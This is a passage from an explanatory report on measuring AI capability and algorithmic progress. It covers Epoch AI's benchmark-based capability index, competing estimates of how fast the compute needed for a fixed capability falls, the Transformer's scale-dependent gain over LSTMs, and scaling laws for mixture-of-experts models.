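The paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97 and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts that these models would score 23%, 48% and 88%. In practice, the scores are known, and a program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them with the smallest squared error.

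Most models have been tested on only a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, their scores can't be compared directly, but a third model's scores on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. Because only models tested on several benchmarks provide these links, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores.

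The formula does not fix the scale, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index rescales the paper's values, so OpenAI's o1 scores about 143 on the index, while o1 on its high setting scores 2.28 in the paper. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

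Scores predicted from a single number per model accounted for 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on programming tasks and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. When Ho and colleagues removed random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, the yearly rise in frontier capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials, compared with 0.55 with the full set. However, the number measures benchmark performance. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

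Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fitting method on 4 November 2026. Its *Publications* page lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry and gives two reasons for it: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly. The old fit produced a single best value for each model. To get an error bar, Ho and colleagues shifted one model's capability until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%, an arbitrary cutoff that doesn't translate into a probability. A Bayesian fit gives a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, which can be used to calculate how likely it is that one model is more capable than another. The compute results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* come from the older fit.

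### The index against compute

Ho and colleagues fitted the index without using any information about compute or release dates, so nothing in its construction forces it to rise with compute. It does rise, and roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They describe the relation as

C_m = k · log F_m + b

where F_m is the model's training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is the slope and b is the quality of the methods and data. This has the same form as Ruan and colleagues' line for a single family.

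Only three model families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data to measure the slope k while the recipe stayed fixed. The slope was 0.18 for the original LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Multiplying by ln 10 gives gains of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 capability units for every tenfold increase in compute. The average, 0.39, is about the distance from GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low figure for Llama 3.1 but found no reason to discard it.

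When they instead drew one line through all the models with compute estimates, the slope was steeper: k = 0.22, or 0.51 units per tenfold increase in compute. They expected this because developers improved their methods during the same years in which they increased compute, so a line through models from different dates includes some of the benefit of better methods. The slope measures how much more capable larger models have typically been, rather than how much an existing model would gain if its developer trained it with more compute.

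### Two ways to measure the drift

Better methods raise b over time, so a fit made on older models underestimates the scores of newer ones. In Epoch AI's chart, for example, DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 score above older models trained with the same compute. Researchers usually express this drift as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, which is a compute-equivalent gain measured over time.

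One way to track the relation over time is to fix a score and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. The researcher takes the first model to reach the score and each later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. Ho and colleagues did this for ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. They call the method "quite unreliable" because each line is fitted to so few models.

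The main danger is that two models released close together can give an absurdly fast rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, a 5× gain each month would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times. The estimates are also biased towards fast rates, because each line runs through record-setting models with low compute, and a model is more likely to set a record if its compute has been underestimated.

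Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same approach to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different index that averages ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress reports his median as 16× a year. When he weighted the capability levels by how much he trusted each one, he got nearly 60×. Rates at individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Those developers can train on the outputs of existing models, so his rate is a poor guide to how much further the leading developer could get with a fixed budget.

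The other approach is to fit one equation to all the models, with terms for both compute and date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this for loss, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8× reduction per year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a reduction of 64× to 1.5× per year. The study covers only pretraining, not improvements from post-training.

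Ho and colleagues took the slope k of capability against log compute from the three Llama families and used it to calculate each model's intercept b from its capability and compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, this gives about 6× a year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in slope changes the estimate a lot. Llama 2's slope gives 4×, Llama 3.1's gives 20×, and the steeper line through all models gives 2.7×. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×.

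| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Joint fit, loss, pretraining only | about 3× | 1.5–64× (90% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Slopes from three families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Lines at fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× across bands |
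| Scher | Lines at fixed score | 16× (median), nearly 60× (weighted) | 2–30,000× across levels |
| Anson Ho | Personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Anson Ho, lead author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the published estimates and gave his best guess in the newsletter. The figure is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, for which little public data exists. He warned that it might change from day to day.

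The range matters to anyone who uses a fixed compute figure as a sign of capability. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level today. If that requirement falls 3× a year, it will be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, and if it falls 10× a year, it will be 10^23. The two ends of Ho's interval give 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21, which differ by a factor of more than 600. The error in counting a well-documented model's FLOP is much smaller, a factor of 1.6 for Llama 3-70B.

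### Whitfill's objection

The joint fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that part of this quality is not observed in the data and that developers consider it when deciding how much compute to use. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the estimated effect of compute will include some of the effect of better methods.

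A small calculation shows how this distorts the yearly rate. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year. With unchanged methods, developers would have had to multiply compute by exp(0.55/k) every year to get that gain. If they actually multiplied it by 4, better methods must account for the remaining factor of exp(0.55/k)/4.

| Estimated slope k | Growth in compute needed with unchanged methods | Share left for better methods, if compute grew 4× |
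|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 98× a year | 24× a year |
| 0.17 | 25× a year | 6× a year |
| 0.22 | 12× a year | 3× a year |

Suppose the true slope is 0.17. If better laboratories also use more compute, the large models in the data have an advantage unrelated to their size, so the fitted line is too steep, perhaps 0.22, and the estimated progress in methods drops from 6× to 3×. If better laboratories instead use less compute, the line is too flat and the estimate too high. Whitfill shows that the bias can run in either direction and can be large. Ho concedes in the newsletter that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

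It is hard to tell from public data which case applies. DeepSeek-V2 combined good methods with modest compute, but most of the leading closed models have no reliable compute estimate, and those estimates are needed to tell whether the best laboratories also use the most compute. Measuring k within one family, as Ho and colleagues did, removes much of the problem because the recipe stays fixed, but it leaves a much smaller sample. With three families of four models each, the slope could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.20, and the rates implied by those slopes differ by a factor of five.

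Ho still thinks the compute needed for a fixed capability falls severalfold each year. He points out that different methods produce rates of that order, as do studies of computer vision, statements from AI companies, and direct comparisons of individual models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 gives 2–5× a year). This is a reasonable argument against a rate close to zero, but much weaker support for 10× over 3×, because the estimates are not independent. Ho is an author of two of the studies, Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, and all three studies depend on models whose compute is public or can be estimated.

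Similar rates may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a rate of about 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. The Gundlach rate reflects the cost of running models, not of training them, and Amodei's figure may, according to the post, count some hardware gains twice.

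The post's objection to the 8-month figure is that gains from better algorithms can depend on scale. Suppose developers switch to a new architecture and then change only the size of their training runs. If the new architecture's advantage over the old one is ten times larger at today's compute than it was at the time of the switch, a method that assumes a constant gain will record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, although nobody has improved an algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k may change as methods improve, but they had too few frontier models at widely different levels of compute to test this.

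## From LSTMs to Transformers

Published models rarely show whether a new architecture only shifts the line of capability against compute or also changes its slope. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs on the same text at a range of sizes and compared how fast the loss fell. The largest difference they found was between the Transformer and the LSTM, a design it replaced.

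### The two designs

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much to pass on to the prediction. Anything the network uses from earlier in the text must fit in that memory. The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, removes this limit with attention, which lets each token use information directly from every earlier one.

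The two designs also use hardware differently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recurrent network such as the LSTM needs n successive steps to process n tokens, while a Transformer processes them all at once. However, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this overhead outweighs the benefit in small models, and cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale.

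### What Gundlach and colleagues trained

The experiment compares three kinds of network. The LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017, just before Transformers became dominant. The "modern" Transformer has the components that developers now use, and the "retro" Transformer is the same network with four of those components reverted to roughly their 2017 versions. All three were trained on C4, a collection of web text, with the same tokenizer. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. Llama 3-70B is over two thousand times larger than the largest of these networks. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

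The researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design, because a badly tuned LSTM would have made the Transformer look better than it is. They tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs and fitted a curve to the results to find the best rate at each size. They then fitted a formula for the best rate at any size.

They then trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that each run would pass through its most efficient point before it ended. For each amount of compute they kept the lowest loss that any size of model had reached. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

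L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

| Design | A | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 |

### A gain that grows with scale

The modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM is 7.9 when the loss is 3.4 above the floor and 29 when the loss is 2.5 above it. Extrapolated to the compute typical of 2017, about 2 × 10^18 FLOP on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain is about 77, roughly ten times the gain at the smallest of these scales.

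The growth follows from the exponents. Write C_T for the Transformer's compute and C_L for the compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss. Setting the two fitted formulas equal gives

C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C_T^0.39

so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The rounded constants in the table above give these values for the modern Transformer:

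| Loss above the floor | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7× |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25× |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 210× |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 1,100× |

The first two rows fall a little short of the published 7.9 and 29 because of rounding. The 2017 figure of 77 matches the retro Transformer's line, which is the fairer comparison for that year. The modern line would give about 120. The last two rows lie far beyond anything the researchers trained.

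These are very weak language models. At a loss of 5.3 (3.4 plus the floor), a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%. That probability is about 1.2% at a loss of 4.4 and 14% at a loss of 2, which is roughly Chinchilla's loss.

### Changes to the Transformer since 2017

Gundlach and colleagues also measured the effect of individual components by swapping one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

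| Component | What it does | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | bends the signal inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | marks the order of the tokens | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of normalization | keeps a layer's numbers in a stable range | after each block | before each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | rescales those numbers | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
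| Learning-rate schedule | shrinks the adjustments during training | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05× |

If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured reduction was only 1.33 times. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted reduction is 21.7 times and the measured one is the 7.9 given above, so the whole shortfall arises among the later components. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern Transformer suit one another, and that a single outdated part does more harm there than it did in a design of its own period.

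The size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted lines. The training curves themselves give a gain of 2.7 for the modern over the retro Transformer, not far below the predicted 3.55. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no shortfall in their runs. They added layer normalization, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention to a small copy of GPT-2. The combined gain was 3.5 at 50 million parameters and 1.8 at 110 million, both close to the product of the separate gains. A gain that halves when the model doubles in size would be odd for changes that they class as independent of compute. But they stopped every run after 50,000 steps, and the larger model would need about 600,000 to converge, so their runs are weak evidence of how the gain changes with scale.

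The components barely changed the exponent, which was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the retro one. By these fits, a tenfold increase in compute raises the modern Transformer's advantage by about a tenth. Switching the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters, from the older SGD to AdamW gave a 1.67× gain and also barely changed the exponent.

A later experiment supports a small gain from components at higher compute and on a different measure. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using each year's publicly known recipe from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. At the largest budget, six years of changes to the model recipe gave a gain of 3.7. They expect the true error to be larger than their error bars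 because they could tune only a few settings. They also note that some components mainly keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

This part of the evidence is reassuring for prediction. A forecaster who fitted a scaling law to 2017 Transformers and applied it to Transformers with newer components would need to correct it by a factor of 1.3 to 4, and could measure most of that correction in a small experiment.

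### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

Developers also changed how they divided compute between parameters and data, and the gain from this grows with scale although the network stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it without training anything. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as true and fed it the sizes that Kaplan's rule recommends:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

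At 10^22 FLOP the rule gives about 40 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or one token per parameter. The formula then shows how much less compute a balanced model would need to reach the same loss.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's allocation |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

Kaplan's rule uses too much data below 10^18 FLOP and too little above it, and the two rules roughly agree near 10^18. Above 10^18, the data penalty dominates the loss. Since the amount of data D grows only as C^0.27 and the penalty shrinks as D^−0.28, the penalty falls as about C^−0.08, while a balanced model's loss above the floor falls as about C^−0.15.

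Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7 for 2023 levels of compute, but they used the original published constants, with β rounded to 0.28. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.3 at that scale. At 10^24 FLOP it gives about 8, less than half the value from the original constants. The corrected figures agree better with the range of 1.75 to 4 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

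### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better pretraining methods had improved performance by 2023 by the same amount as using 22,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain this figure. It comes from extending the paper's eight-month halving time over the years from 2014 to 2023, which the paper calls a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in its data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. The paper also warns that the extrapolation ignores the possibility that methods work better at some scales than at others.

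Gundlach and colleagues multiplied together the gains they had measured, calculated or taken from the literature. For gains that depend on scale, they used the values at 2023 compute levels.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes: components, and 2× credited to mixture-of-experts models | 2.6× | 12% |
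| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The researchers compare shares in logarithms because gains multiply and logarithms add. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The mistake in the Chinchilla constants does not affect this share, because they derived the Kaplan Transformer's efficiency by dividing the retro Transformer's efficiency by the calculated gain. If that gain is 2.3 instead of 3.7, the first row rises to about 570 and the total stays the same.

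The total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better data, better tokenizers and small innovations they did not cover. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930× for the same period, so revising small experiments changed the total by a factor of two.

The total also depends on which compute figure is used for 2023. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend through notable AI models of every kind, which reaches 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025 and grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. That puts 2023 at about 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that year, is nearly two thousand times higher. At GPT-4's compute, the same fitted lines would give a total of around 40,000×, almost twice the figure they are supposed to explain. The rough agreement at 10^22 FLOP is therefore hard to treat as confirmation.

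At any plausible budget, much of the measured gain came from using more compute on an architecture that already existed. Forethought, a research organization, calculates this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from the paper's earlier version. As compute grew, the gain over the LSTM reached a factor of 21,400 by 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have reached 155, and most of that would still have come from the Transformer.

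The choice of reference architecture matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. The gain over an LSTM grows exponentially, while the gain over an ordinary dense Transformer stays at 2. A developer who already uses Transformers can judge how much the newer design would help only from the second comparison.

### Other estimates of the Transformer's gain

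*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a much smaller gain for the Transformer, 7.2×, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate comes from published results on 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The fitted equation uses the same exponents for all models but multiplies predicted loss by a separate constant for Transformers, which came out 4.6% lower than the constant for the other models. Loss falls so slowly with compute in this fit that the other models would need much more compute to make up that difference.

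This equation can hardly detect a gain that grows with scale, whatever the data. Its estimate is 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25, while the fits of Gundlach and colleagues imply that the gain rises nearly tenfold over the same range. The paper also tried versions with exponents that change over time, and they predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred version. The published results are too noisy to show whether the gain grows with scale.

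Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the translation results in Vaswani and colleagues' original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and an earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a combination of several convolutional networks that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. Convolutional networks aren't LSTMs, and combining several models multiplies the training compute for a modest improvement, which makes the older system look inefficient. The results also measure translation quality, not loss on general text.

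Gundlach and colleagues contrast their own small-scale gain with a 60× figure that they attribute to *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That figure matches an older result that the paper only quotes, from Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that a Transformer needed 61 times less compute for translation than a 2014 system.

| Estimate | Gain over earlier designs | Scale | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
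| Gundlach and colleagues, near the sizes trained | 7.9–29× | 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP | loss on web text |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | about 77× | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | loss on web text |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20–50× | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP | translation quality |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 7.2× (3.3–45.7×) | 10^25 FLOP | loss on published benchmarks |

Near 10^19 FLOP, the translation results are within a factor of a few of the extrapolated lines, which is some support for extending the lines that far. There is no comparison to check the lines against at 10^22 FLOP and above.

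### How far the lines reach

Epoch AI describes the extrapolation as "heroically" covering five orders of magnitude, from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to budgets of 10^23. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The gain at 10^22 FLOP of Transformer training is relative to an LSTM that reaches the same loss, which by the fitted constants would need about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than any LSTM the researchers trained. Even the gain of 29 requires extrapolating the fitted line, because an LSTM reaches that loss only at around 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The exponent was fitted to LSTM runs that span about one order of magnitude, between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP.

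The statistical error on the exponent is only ±0.001, but it measures just how closely the points follow the line within that range. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recalculated the total for 2023 with the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the lines from there, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead held the constant A fixed, which also changes the losses at the scales they measured, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. Changing the assumed floor between 1.6 and 2.2 made much less difference.

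The LSTMs had one layer at every size and only grew wider, while the Transformers also grew deeper, from 2 layers to 16. Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which one layer was best at about 10 million parameters. In their own test, a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. This is good evidence for networks of this size, but it does not show that one layer would still be best with a million times more training compute.

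The vocabulary causes a related problem. Each network stores one vector for each of 50,257 possible tokens. This table takes up less than half of the parameters in the largest Transformer, but about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million in the largest LSTM, leaving little more than a million to process text. Making such an LSTM bigger mostly enlarges the table, and its loss might fall faster at sizes where the table no longer makes up most of the parameters. Small models have given a misleading exponent before. Gundlach and colleagues list small sizes and a failure to count vocabulary parameters among the reasons Kaplan's rule was wrong.

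Tuning could also narrow the gap. A 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference between SGD and Adam in training Transformers, where researchers had long believed SGD was far worse. Few people have looked for the best way to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that a thorough search might improve them. They also left out recurrent designs from after 2018.

Other choices in the experiment probably favoured the LSTM. The models saw only 128 tokens at a time, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that Transformers may have a larger advantage over recurrent networks in texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Because an LSTM has to compress a long document into a fixed-size memory, it could stop improving with more compute. The Transformer's advantage would then grow without limit, and the LSTM's line would overstate its performance.

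Earlier studies give mixed support for a difference in exponents. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared translation models, including a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer parts, and found little difference in how their loss fell with more data. A small research group could afford a direct test. The fitted lines predict that an LSTM needs 60 to 90 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP, so the group could train LSTMs of several depths at 10^20 FLOP.

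## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models alter the Transformer more than the component changes made since 2017, and many of the largest open models now use this design. Researchers have disagreed about whether its advantage over dense models shrinks, holds steady or grows as training compute rises.

### Routers, experts and active parameters

In each layer of a Transformer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately after attention. An MoE layer replaces this network with several, called experts. A small router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The weights also make the router trainable, because training can adjust them gradually, whereas the choice of experts is all-or-nothing. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads so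 that the router doesn't send most tokens to a few experts.

Granularity is how finely a designer divides the experts. Suppose a layer activates 1 expert out of 8. If the designer cuts every expert into quarters and activates 4 out of 32, each token needs the same compute, but the router can choose among 35,960 combinations instead of 8. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. It can hold knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

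A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, so the 6ND rule has to count active parameters. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with little compute for its time, has 236 billion parameters in total and uses 21 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the active parameters give 6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eleven times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

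Even when applied to active parameters, the 6ND rule underestimates compute because it omits attention operations. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, point out that this omission matters particularly for MoE models. The designs they sampled used between 7 and 17 FLOP per active parameter for each token, although the best ratio fell as the budget grew. They therefore count each layer's operations directly. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) also uses the compute per token instead of 6N.

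### An advantage that seemed to fade

A correct FLOP count still leaves open how much capability those operations buy. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, including dense ones for comparison. They combined six sizes with pools of 2 to 512 experts and three kinds of router: a learned router that balances the loads, a router trained by reinforcement learning, and a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's ID number. Each token used one expert, in every other layer. They fitted this law:

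log L = a log N + b log E + c log N · log E + d

N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts, adjusted so that the effect levels off when there are very few or very many experts. The constant b is negative, so more experts lower the loss. The constant c is positive, so each additional expert helps less in a larger model. For the balanced router, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. The benefit of extra experts is proportional to b + c log N, which reaches zero when log N = 12, at about a trillion active parameters.

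Clark and colleagues' unrounded constants put the cutoff at 937 billion. For the other two routers it was 85 and 83 billion. With 128 experts and the balanced router, the rounded constants give this pattern:

| Active parameters | Dense model with the same loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 52 million | 10× |
| 1 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8× |
| 100 billion | 155 billion | 1.6× |

The cause was largely the amount of training text. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would have had 1.3 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a balanced dense model. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula for dense models, the penalty for limited data at 130 billion tokens is 0.18 at every model size, while the penalty for limited size falls from 0.36 at 1 billion parameters to 0.07 at 100 billion. Extra experts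 add capacity, which helps little at the larger size because a lack of capacity causes little of the loss there. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and that the cutoff would rise with more.

### Longer training and finer experts

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski and colleagues (2024) varied the number of training tokens and split the experts into smaller ones. At a fixed model size, the advantage of MoE grew with longer training, and smaller experts kept lowering the loss. They estimated that a dense Transformer could need more than ten times the compute to match the best MoE designs.

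Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, from an overlapping team, fitted a single law to dense and MoE models:

L = a E^δ N^(α + γ ln E) + b E^ω D^(β + ζ ln E) + c

A dense model is the case of one expert. The number of experts appears in the multipliers and also in the exponents of both N and D, so the law can accommodate an advantage that grows or shrinks with scale. The team fitted it to more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Every token used one expert, and the experts were not subdivided. The law gives these best ways of spending a budget:

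| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense: parameters | Dense: tokens | 32 experts: active parameters | 32 experts: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion |
| 10^21 | 5.7 billion | 29.3 billion | 2.85 billion | 58.4 billion |
| 10^22 | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion |

An MoE model should thus have fewer active parameters than a dense model with the same compute budget and train on more text. Clark and colleagues fixed the token count, which ruled this out. When both designs use their compute optimally, the saving from MoE grows with model size and the number of experts.

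A memory limit can make a dense model the better choice, because an MoE model has to store all its experts even though only a few run at a time. For a model that must fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that 16 experts are best at 10^22 FLOP, 8 at 10^23, and a dense model at 10^24. But MoE models can outperform dense ones without using more memory. When the team trained dense and MoE models with the same total size (1.1 billion parameters) and the same compute, the versions with 2 and 4 experts reached a lower loss.

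### Efficiency leverage

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured this advantage by training more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Their metric, "efficiency leverage", is how much more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as an MoE model.

They first tuned the learning rate and batch size for training runs of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. MoE models did best with larger batches, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. The team then fitted rules for how each design should divide its compute between model size and training tokens. Under these rules, the best use of 10^22 FLOP is to train a dense model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, or an MoE model with about 5 billion active parameters on 320 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they trained each model on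 more than three times its optimal number of tokens, to imitate developers' long training runs.

Tian and colleagues held the compute per token fixed and enlarged the pool of experts from 2 to 256. Loss fell as the active share of experts shrank, and the smallest share they tried, 0.8%, was best at every budget. Loss also fell as they raised granularity (twice the model's internal width divided by the width of an expert) to about 12, but then it rose. Krajewski and colleagues had found no such turning point. One reason Tian and colleagues offer is that the earlier definition of granularity makes experts twice as large at the same nominal value, so the earlier runs didn't reach experts as small. Tian and colleagues also found that one shared expert was generally enough.

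They combined these results in a formula. With the published constants, and with logarithms to base 10 for compute C and base 2 for granularity G, it is

gain = (A + 0.016)^(−p), where p = 0.0761 log C − 1.23 + 0.117 log G − 0.0167 (log G)²

A is the active share of experts and G is the granularity. At 10^22 FLOP, with A = 3.1% and G = 12, p is 0.65 and the gain is 7.2, in line with the team's prediction of "over 7×". With G = 2, the same formula gives a gain of 5.3. The table shows how the gain depends on compute and A when G is 12.

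| Active share of experts | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^22 FLOP | Gain at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 12.5% | 2.6× | 3.6× | 4.8× |
| 3.1% | 4.6× | 7.2× | 12× |
| 0.8% | 6.4× | 11× | 20× |

Two mixture-of-experts models with the same training compute can differ widely in loss, depending mainly on how many experts each can choose from. Compute alone is therefore not enough to forecast their loss accurately.

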